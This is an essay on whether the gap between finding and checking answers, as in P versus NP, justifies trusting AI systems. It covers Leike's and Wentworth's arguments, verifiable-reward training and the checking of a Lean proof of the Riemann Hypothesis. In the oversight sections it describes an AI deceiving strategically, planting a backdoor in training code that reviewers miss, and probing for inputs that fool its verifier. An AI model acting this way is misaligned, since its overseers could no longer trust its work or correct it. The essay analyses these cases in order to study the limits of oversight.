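# Whether the gap between finding and checking answers justifies trust in AI systems

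## Finding an answer and checking one in complexity theory

Computational complexity theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Much of it concerns the difference between finding an answer and checking one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this difference with a jigsaw puzzle. Assembling a large puzzle with no helpful pattern can take a painstaking search through the pieces, but anyone can look at a finished one and see whether it fits together. Complexity theorists define the difference precisely, and their version guarantees much less than the jigsaw suggests. Nearly all of them believe the difference exists for the problems they care about most, but they have not proved it.

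### Polynomial time and the class P

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about objects of some kind, such as whether a given whole number is prime. The particular object is called the input, and its size, usually written n, is the length of the text needed to write it down. A number's size is therefore how many digits it has, not its magnitude, so 1,000,000 has size 7.

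The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two old methods from arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers have a common factor by repeatedly taking remainders. It needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so two 400-digit numbers need around 2,000. Trial division looks for a factor of a single number by dividing it by one candidate after another. For a 400-digit number, that can take roughly 10²⁰⁰ divisions even if the search stops at the square root, which is more than any computer could ever finish.

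Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time, but trial division does not. In *The P versus NP Problem*, Stephen Cook (2022) defines a method as running in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, it takes at most nᵏ + k steps on every input of size n. The usual contrast is with exponential time, where the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies n³ by 8 and 2ⁿ by about 10¹⁵.

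P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. It includes deciding whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1 and whether a number is prime, though mathematicians only proved that the second problem is in P in the early 2000s.

### Satisfiability, certificates and the class NP

The standard example of a problem that looks hard to solve and easy to check is Satisfiability. An input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. In the version called 3-SAT the formula is a list of clauses. Each clause offers three alternatives, and a choice of values has to make at least one alternative true in every clause. Here is a formula with three clauses:

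(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z)

Suppose the proposed assignment is x = true, y = true, z = false. The first and third clauses hold because x is true. The second holds because y is true, even though "not x" is false. This completes the check, and the answer for this formula is yes. Another assignment, x = true, y = false, z = true, satisfies the first clause but fails the second, because all three alternatives there are false.

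An assignment is one choice of true or false for every variable. With three variables there are only eight assignments, so a person could try them all by hand, and five of them work. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, checking a proposed assignment still takes one pass down the list of clauses, with at most 1,200 alternatives to look at. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

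That comparison somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because trying every assignment is not the best known method. Cook's account puts the best proven bound for 3-SAT at roughly 1.5ⁿ steps for n variables. Researchers have since lowered that bound, but even 1.5¹⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10¹⁷, some three trillion times smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. The same imaginary machine, at a billion steps a second, would finish in about 13 years. So the gap between finding and checking depends on the best search method known, and a better method can shrink it.

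The satisfying assignment in this example is a certificate: a short piece of evidence with which one can quickly confirm that the answer is yes. The procedure that reads the input and the proposed certificate, and then accepts or rejects, is the verifier. With those two words the definition of NP is short. A decision problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time verifier and a fixed k such that, for every input w,

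the answer for w is yes if and only if there is some y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, that the verifier accepts together with w.

Here |w| is the length of w, and y is the certificate. The bound on the length of y rules out certificates too long for anyone to read. For Satisfiability, w is the formula and y is the assignment.

Many other problems have the same structure. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. No known general method is much faster than trying every group of 300. But a list of 300 such users is a certificate, because the verifier only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

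NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an older, equivalent definition that used an imaginary machine able to guess. A problem in NP need not be hard, since every problem in P is also in NP: a verifier that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and solve it. Membership in NP therefore limits how long it takes to check an answer, without establishing whether one can be found quickly.

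### What membership in NP guarantees

If a problem is in NP and the answer for some input is yes, then there is a short certificate that the verifier can check quickly. If the answer is no, the verifier rejects anything submitted as a certificate. The definition guarantees only this, but people tend to read two further things into it.

One is that somebody can find the certificate. The definition requires only that it exist. For example, a composite number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and any such divisor is a certificate that one division can confirm. The polynomial-time test for primes lets a computer establish that a number of several hundred digits is composite, and so has such a divisor, without finding one. Finding one is the factoring problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption scheme, which protects payments over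 the internet, depends on there being none that works in practice.

For Satisfiability, however, a fast method that only answered yes or no would also provide a fast way to find a satisfying assignment. Cook describes a procedure that sets the first variable of a satisfiable formula to true and uses the method to check whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. If it is, the variable stays true; if not, it must be false. The procedure then moves to the next variable, so a formula with 100 variables has a complete satisfying assignment after 100 checks. Whether Satisfiability is in P is therefore a question about whether satisfying assignments can be found quickly.

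The definition guarantees a certificate only for yes answers, though people also read it as guaranteeing one for no answers. A formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable only if all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments fail, and finding one that fails doesn't rule out the others. So when the verifier rejects a proposed certificate, it hasn't shown that the answer is no, only that this certificate doesn't work. Whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of some other kind is a separate open problem, and most theorists expect that some do not.

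### An open question about growth in the worst case

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose yes answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In 1971 Cook showed that Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in NP into a question about whether some formula is satisfiable. Leonid Levin arrived at a similar notion independently, and Richard Karp soon showed that 20 more problems have the same property. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give one for every problem in NP.

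Nobody has found such a method or proved that there is none, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, lists the problem as unsolved. It remains open whether or not the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are correct. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that these algorithms, which are still under outside examination, would refute a stronger assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most complexity theorists, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP are different, but Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms are respectable evidence for this belief, but anyone who says that finding is harder than checking for problems in NP is relying on a conjecture.

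The conjecture also doesn't imply that any particular input is hard, because complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as its inputs get longer. A program can answer any one formula immediately if it has that answer stored. "Satisfiability is hard" is a claim about how running time grows over an infinite collection of formulas as they get longer.

The classes are also defined by worst-case running time. A method's running time for inputs of size n is the longest it takes on any input of that size, so a rare family of hard formulas can make it slow by this standard even if it handles the rest quickly. Average-case analysis instead measures how long the method typically takes on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The two measures can differ greatly. Cook points out that P and NP could be different even if some polynomial-time method solved every NP problem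 on most inputs, which would bring many of the practical benefits of P = NP and might make cryptography impossible. Programs that solve Satisfiability already do well on many formulas that come up in practice, which Fortnow notes is compatible with P ≠ NP.

Even if P equals NP, finding answers could still be impractical, because a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow for anyone to use. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size 10. Theorists tolerate this because most of the natural problems they know to be in P have turned out to have usable algorithms. Checking an answer can be impractical for the same reason, since the definition of NP requires only that the check run in polynomial time.

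### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Complexity theorists often imagine that the certificate comes from a second party, the prover, who supplies an answer along with whatever evidence might get the verifier to accept it. The prover may be honest or may be trying to pass off a wrong answer, and the definition of NP puts no limit on its computing power. A good verifier is complete, meaning that it accepts correct answers when an honest prover argues for them, and sound, meaning that it rejects wrong answers with high probability whatever the prover does. The verifier for Satisfiability meets both conditions without any chance of error. It always accepts a satisfying assignment, and nothing the prover sends can make it accept an unsatisfiable formula, so it doesn't need to trust the prover. Other proof systems let the verifier choose its checks at random, which reduces its work but introduces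 a small chance of error. Some also give the prover and verifier access to an oracle, a source of answers that they can consult without seeing how it works. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, whose oracle answers every question correctly by definition. A database or a person's judgment can also serve as an oracle, but then someone has to assume that its answers are right.

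## The argument from easy checking to safe oversight

AI companies train their systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike expects the method to start failing as AI systems take on harder work, because people's ability to reliably judge difficult tasks does not improve as AI does. An overseer, the person or weaker model that judges a stronger system's work, would then be rating answers it cannot assess. Leike's proposed solution relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which he illustrates with P and NP.

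### Who makes the argument

Leike's main example is a language model that writes an entire codebase. People who review the code unaided will miss some subtle bugs. But a second model can point to a line and an input that makes it fail, and the reviewer can then confirm a bug they would not have found. Leike wants to repeat this process with harder tasks. An assistant trained on tasks that people can judge unaided would help them judge harder ones, those judgments would train a better assistant, and so on. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, relies partly on the same principle. Leike says he doesn't know how to tell when a task has become so hard that people should stop trusting the assistant.

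Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI, gives evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If P and NP differ, this is formally true for a large class of problems. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers can assess work in far less time than it takes to do.

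Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 62% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are right, since two committees can make the same mistake. Leike claims only that the figures support his principle for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

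Leike extends the principle to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If people can judge this research more easily than they can produce it, they can have AI systems produce it and spend their own time judging it. He adds that if they can't, human researchers are in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince others. Whether people can judge this research well enough is in dispute, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses evaluation problems first among the ways Leike's plan might fail.

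*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the outlook of Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. On Wentworth's account, Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work to AI systems, and he has summarised his reason as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth connects this with HCH, a model of Christiano's in which a person does a little work on a question and passes the rest to AI systems, which do the same until the remaining pieces are small enough to answer immediately. A commenter on Wentworth's piece cautions that Christiano withdrew from public discussion of AI safety when he went to work for the US government, so his writings may not reflect his current views.

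### The argument in six premises

Neither Leike nor Christiano sets the argument out as a formal inference. A version strong enough to support reliance on a more capable system would need all of these premises:

1. There is an exact test of correctness, a rule that settles for every input and answer whether the answer is right.
2. Right answers come with something short to check.
3. The verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, among the answers that it will actually receive.
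4. The overseer has the facts that the check requires.
5. The overseer can afford the check.
6. Answers that pass the check justify relying on the system that gave them.

Satisfiability meets the first five premises. The formula is the test, and the assignment is short. The verifier never accepts a wrong assignment, the formula and assignment contain everything it needs, and for 400 clauses it checks at most 1,200 alternatives. The sixth premise has no counterpart in the theory of NP. A verifier for Satisfiability confirms that one assignment works but doesn't assess the prover. Leike's plan tries to avoid relying on the sixth premise where it can. He says people should mistrust the model and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate, but this protects them only while they evaluate everything they use.

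The exceptions that Leike lists show how the other premises can fail. An encrypted picture of a dog is easy to make, but nobody can confirm what it shows without the key, which the overseer lacks. (An audience member at his talk pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since they are very hard to forge without the secret key but anyone can verify them.) Buyers of nutritional supplements rarely know whether the pills contain what the label lists, because testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment.

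Leike uses training code as an example of how a verifier can be fooled. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. An evaluator who did not know this could read training code written by a malicious system and find nothing wrong. Leike also wonders whether code is still easier to review than to write when the reviewer is afraid to run it, and thinks that rewriting it from scratch might sometimes be less work.

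The premises also matter for what AI systems can learn, because an automatic check can supply the training signal. Jason Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is about this link.

### Why the argument does not need P ≠ NP

None of the six premises is about how hard it is to find an answer. If someone proved that P equals NP and published a fast, practical algorithm for Satisfiability, checking an assignment would be just as quick and a wrong one would still fail, so the verifier would deserve as much trust as it does now. But an overseer with the algorithm could find a satisfying assignment without help, and would have less reason to consult a stronger system.

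The difficulty of finding answers explains why people delegate the search to AI, but it gives them no reason to believe the results. This difficulty is easily confused with ease of checking because the standard examples have both. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, suggests that people can tolerate unreliable AI when verifying a solution is far easier than generating it. His example is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible to factor, although confirming the right factors takes a split second. That check protects the user however hard factoring is. A fast factoring method would ruin much of the internet's encryption, but multiplying two proposed factors would be as quick and conclusive as before.

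A proof that P and NP differ would also not help an overseer whose task lies outside NP, or whose checks run in polynomial time but still take a century. One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* put the probability that P equals NP at 10 to 15%, which is high by the standards of the field. Someone could change that estimate to 0% or 100% without changing their mind about any of the six premises.

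### Wentworth's halting program

Wentworth's best-known objection is that the intuition comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that people who have spent years thinking about P and NP have been studying problems selected for easy checking, since that is what puts a problem in NP. They can conclude only that verification is easier than generation among problems that are easy to verify, which Wentworth remarks is much less impressive.

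He then gives a case where the order is reversed. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Write H(x) for the statement "program x halts", and compare two tasks:

- Generation: produce some program x for which H(x) is true.
- Verification: given a program x, determine whether H(x) is true.

The first is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops is enough. The second is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every x.

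If a program halts, a complete record of its run is a kind of certificate, since a verifier can confirm step by step that the program halted. A certificate in NP must be short, but this record can be too long for anyone to check, even when the program is short, because no computable function of a program's length limits how many steps it may take before halting.

A commenter on the post offered an example without undecidability. Multiplying two primes produces a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, but the obvious way to recognise a large semiprime that somebody else has made is to factor it, which is slow. The generator has an advantage because it started from the factors. If it hands them over with the number, the verifier needs only to multiply them and test that each is prime. Another commenter made the same complaint about the halting example, saying that whoever wrote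 the program had not supported the claim that it halts. A verifier can demand a proof and send back any that is too hard to follow.

Several commenters also objected that Wentworth had changed what "generation" means. In an NP problem, the input is fixed and the task is to find a solution for it. In the halting example, whoever generates the answer also chooses the program, and can choose one whose answer they already know. The objection is fair if the example is meant to refute a claim about NP. The worry about AI remains, though, because a system asked for a plan or a program usually has wide freedom over what to submit.

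### Borderline cases and who chooses them

The most sustained reply in that thread began from everyday experience. People review papers more easily than they write them, often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. According to the reply, the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge, which is true of much simpler things. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts, and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, can reject it and ask for another.

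In the terms used for proof systems, the sand-pile reply gives up completeness to preserve soundness. An overseer might use a test that another commenter proposed and accept only programs with no loops or recursive calls. All such programs halt, so the test never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects many that would halt. That loss is tolerable if the stronger system can do enough useful work in the permitted form. In the halting case it clearly can, at least for simple jobs, but this is much less clear for the work people most want from advanced AI.

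Other commenters argued that undecidability is irrelevant because an overseer never has to judge all programs. The halting theorem rules out a single method that works on every input, but for any one program, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. This is correct but doesn't help an overseer who can't tell which of the two to use. A better version of the reply is that anyone who claims that undecidability threatens oversight must identify a particular output that an AI system can produce more easily than its overseer can verify it, and the halting theorem alone doesn't provide one.

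The response from Wentworth's side was that an adversary brings the "for all" back. If the system is trying to get a bad answer through, it will search for an input on which the verifier fails, so the verifier must cope with anything it might be sent. Asking for a clearer case is then weak protection, because the dangerous submission already looks clear. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can reject, from those the reviewer misreads but feels sure of. The sand-pile reply deals with the unsure cases. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely feel sure of something they had misread, but granted that bugs do slip past code review.

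The two sides also read the everyday examples differently. In the thread on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the critic observed that people tend to outsource jobs that are easy to check, and that reviewing looks easy partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side replied that under such a rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching problems. That is plausible when a missed problem is one bad paper among thousands, or when the prospect of being caught deters the system from causing problems. But it is a poor standard when a single missed problem could be catastrophic, which is the kind of case that concerns Wentworth.

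The optimist asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after somebody has pointed it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and laypeople had found it fairly easy to recognise once it was explained. The critic replied that people would mostly fail to notice hard-to-confirm vulnerabilities even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The critic also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct rebuttal, but a third commenter answered that juries may misunderstand the legal criteria or ignore them. The optimist then proposed measuring whether a flaw takes one hour to notice, or ten, or a hundred, in settings where the truth eventually comes out. Software security is one such setting, because anyone who claims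 to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

That proposal is the most useful part of the exchange because it provides a way to measure premise 3, that the verifier is rarely fooled. The contest entries test only part of that premise. They suggest that people can confirm a flaw when someone shows it to them, which is how Leike's bug-finding assistant is supposed to help, but they provide little evidence about flaws that no assistant mentions.

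### "Easier than doing" and "easy"

"Verification is easier than generation" means that checking a piece of work well enough takes less effort than producing it. Oversight requires that checking take no more effort than the overseer can spend. If a design takes a million hours to produce and 100,000 hours to check, verification is easier than generation, but an overseer with a hundred hours still can't check the design. The same overseer can comfortably check a task that takes one hour to do and two to check, even though checking is harder than doing it, but they might as well do the task themselves.

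One commenter's argument for P ≠ NP runs into this distinction. If procedure A finds a proof for a yes-or-no problem whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none, then a new verifier can ignore whatever the prover sends, run A itself, and accept if A finds a proof. This verifier does no more work than A, so checking never has to be harder than finding if the proof system can be chosen freely. The argument is sound, but it is of little help to an overseer who cannot run A. If A is far more capable than the overseer, checking may still be too hard for the overseer even when it is no harder than finding.

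Much of the dispute between Wentworth and Christiano's defenders comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than finding with the claim that checking is easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy in some sense. Wentworth thinks that if he researched the goods in his own house, such as the refrigerator and the desk chair, he would find most of them bad in ways he hadn't noticed, and that their makers have little reason to fix faults buyers can't see. He expects alignment work done by AI systems to have the same sort of hidden faults.

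A commenter who shares Christiano's view replied that a refrigerator's hidden faults would count against their claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. Another pointed out that sitting in a chair to see whether it is comfortable is easier than making one. Wentworth answered, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that chairs also hurt people's necks after hours of use, and that people don't trace the pain back to the chair. People can outsource the properties of a product that are easy to check, but those are usually not all the properties that matter. This doesn't refute the claim that checking is easier than making (c < g), since building the chair wouldn't have revealed the sore neck any sooner, but it does show that a buyer's check can miss things the buyer cares about.

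The refrigerator example also shows that a task can fall outside NP for a reason unrelated to computing power. Wentworth says he could not write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A proof wouldn't help him either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them. A commenter responded that choosing a refrigerator isn't a "problem" in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP too, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the best refrigerator by Wentworth's values. If he had a quickly computable function that scored each refrigerator by those values, he could score them all and take the best, and the problem would be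 in P. He lacks an exact test of correctness, which is the first of the six premises, and he couldn't get one from any result about P and NP.

Other participants denied that Christiano holds the absolute view. One said that Christiano treats hiring as hard because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. The commenter who shares his view added that the case for having AI systems do safety research doesn't depend on easy checking. Suppose people have built systems twice as capable as themselves and must next align systems four times as capable. If the first systems are aligned, using them for the research improves the odds. If they aren't, more research by humans alone probably wouldn't have changed much anyway. This is a serious argument for delegating, but an overseer can't use it to determine whether the first systems are aligned, so it gives no grounds for trusting their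 results.

Wentworth says that a single property people can't verify is enough to block the outsourcing of alignment if their survival depends on it, even if other important properties are easy to check. His candidates include strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI. He still gives successful outsourcing of most alignment work a significant probability, though he wouldn't expect it to usually work.

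### The generator's freedom of choice

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) uses formal grammars to explain a more general reason why making something can be easier than judging it. A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of symbols belong to a language. A program can generate a string by applying the rules in any order, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of rules applied. To recognise a string, it has to determine whether some sequence of rules could have produced it. For context-free grammars, a common type, a standard method takes time that grows with the cube of the string's length, and for the most powerful grammars no method always works.

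Peyrichou rejects the conclusion that generating is easy and recognising is hard. A generator that must satisfy tight constraints, such as expressing a particular meaning, can face an NP-hard problem, one at least as hard as every problem in NP. The recogniser is always constrained, because somebody else has chosen its input, while the generator is constrained only if its task makes it so. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* surveys known results and contains no experiments, but its point also applies to the disputes about halting programs and refrigerators. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* made a similar point about code: someone writing it can stay within the part of the subject they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever is there.

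An overseer can take some of this freedom away. Most websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. As a commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* noted, they instead accept a much simpler notation, such as Markdown, which makes harmful content far easier to exclude. Users can still write almost anything they want, and the site no longer has to judge arbitrary code. The rule against loops similarly makes it easier to verify that a program halts, but it restricts programmers much more, since most useful programs contain loops.

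## Where automatic checking has trained stronger systems

A website that accepts only Markdown makes checking easier by limiting what users can submit. AI companies mostly choose tasks that a program can already check instead, and use those checks to train their models. The results are the best evidence for the argument from easy checking. Short programs have helped train systems to solve problems that the programs themselves cannot solve. In November 2026, proof checkers took about a day to confirm a proof too long for anyone to read.

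### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback with an automatic check. Suppose the task is to find a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The model reads the formula and writes several answers, say eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
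2. A program takes the assignment at the end of each answer and goes through the clauses. An answer that satisfies every clause gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the average reward of the group from each answer's own reward. If two of the eight passed, the average is 0.25, so those two end up with 0.75 and the other six with −0.25.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers with positive values become more probable and answers with negative values less so. Larger values produce larger adjustments.

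Companies use several variants of steps 3 and 4 and repeat the cycle over many tasks. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and the checking program doesn't contain one. The model learns from its own successes, so it can in principle become better at the task than the people who wrote the check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a clear case in January 2025. It trained a language model on problems with automatic checks, without an intermediate stage of imitating worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

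The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. When all eight answers fail, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from that formula. If each answer has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eight passes is only about 8%. So an easy check isn't enough to make a hard problem learnable, and trainers usually need easier problems that lead up to it. The check also covers only the end of the answer, so if a model reaches a correct assignment through faulty reasoning, training reinforces that reasoning too.

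Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem instantly, and good test cases let a reviewer check a program without reading its code. An answer key is less useful for overseeing a stronger system, though, because somebody must already have solved the problem. Checking a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem requires no key, so it works just as well on a formula that nobody has solved.

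### Search guided by a scoring program

A check can also improve answers without any change to the model that writes them. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, does this for problems whose solutions a program can score. A person writes the scoring program and supplies code for a first solution, which can be poor. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the scoring program evaluates each new version. The system keeps versions that score well and gives them to the language model to change further. Wei describes the process as a very clever form of guess-and-check.

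One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The scoring program only has to check that the 11 neither overlap nor stick out, and then measure the outer hexagon. Wei notes that the system doesn't need to do well on other problems, as machine-learning researchers would normally want, because people want the answer to this one.

However, a good score doesn't show that a solution is the best possible. The positions of the 11 hexagons are a certificate that an outer hexagon of a given size is large enough, but they give no evidence that every smaller one is too small. Similarly, one failed assignment doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

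### Verifier's law

Wei generalises from such cases to what he calls verifier's law. He proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability, in his account, depends on five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds. A new diet fails this condition, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it takes years.
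3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's claim is an observation about how AI has progressed, not a theorem. He gives no way to measure ease of training or verifiability, so "proportional" can't be meant literally. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed. But he also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore has the weakness Wentworth found in intuitions about NP. Researchers selected the benchmarks for easy checking, so few hard-to-check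 ones exist for comparison.

Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes is an awkward case for the law. The task fully meets the first four conditions, but nobody is known to have trained a model to do it. It fails the fifth because a wrong factor gives no useful hint about the right one. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples, but this doesn't help when every attempt scores zero. A defender of the law could argue that factoring such numbers isn't "possible to solve", but nobody has proved this. If any failure can be explained this way, the law is very hard to refute.

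Wei's five conditions also differ from what an overseer needs. A continuous reward helps a model learn, but it gives an overseer no extra reason to accept the final answer. None of the conditions concerns how a model will behave on tasks that have no check.

### What a verifier can add in theory

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves a theorem about how much verifiers can help in a narrower situation, where a language model has to write a text that satisfies some constraint. The analysis treats the model as an oracle and adds a process verifier, which checks whether an unfinished text can still be completed in a way that satisfies the constraint. Even in very simple settings, a problem that is intractable for the model alone can become tractable with this verifier.

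A process verifier helps by letting a generator settle an answer piece by piece, as in Stephen Cook's procedure for satisfying a formula one variable at a time. Suppose a generator must produce one particular string of 100 zeros and ones, with no information about which one. If it can only submit complete strings, it needs about 2⁹⁹ guesses on average. With a process verifier that checks partial strings, it needs at most 100 checks, one for each position.

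Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The corresponding method draws one token at a time and discards any that the verifier rejects. In the paper's experiments, a version that could also erase its last few tokens was more efficient and accurate than several standard methods and produced more varied text.

The theorem proves that the right kind of verifier can help enormously, but it assumes a powerful verifier that someone still has to build. For Satisfiability, a process verifier would have to determine whether a partly completed assignment can still be extended to a satisfying one. Anyone who could do this quickly could use Cook's procedure to solve the entire problem quickly. The usual verifier is fast because it checks only finished assignments.

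### The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

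On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a post on the blog thezvi. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a printed proof would have been too long for anyone to check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

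The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the result the next day. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers four things:

1. The statement is right. The definition of the Riemann Hypothesis comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built the whole library without errors and obtained the same export file, which is a raw record of the finished proof.
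3. The theorem matches the statement. The community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the export.

The third item matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. An author could redefine a familiar term somewhere in 17 million lines so that a theorem labelled "Riemann Hypothesis" was really about something trivial, and readers would be unlikely to find that line. With the separate file, people have to examine only the statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it. The hypothesis itself is two lines long. One of its conditions excludes the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires it to have a value. Experts in both fields need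 to read the definition because of details like this.

An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists the axioms behind the library's five main theorems. These theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

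Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also recorded how long the checks took. The library has 175,187 modules, or separate files, and the export unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, accepted the full export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds using 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean's own kernel had accepted every module by about 18:17 UTC on the day of the announcement. It was slower with the export because it runs on a single thread, and it hadn't finished that evening.

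Some checkers didn't accept the proof immediately. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, didn't support one kind of definition in it and stopped without a verdict. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. These failures of completeness delayed the acceptance of a correct proof, but couldn't have caused anyone to accept a false one.

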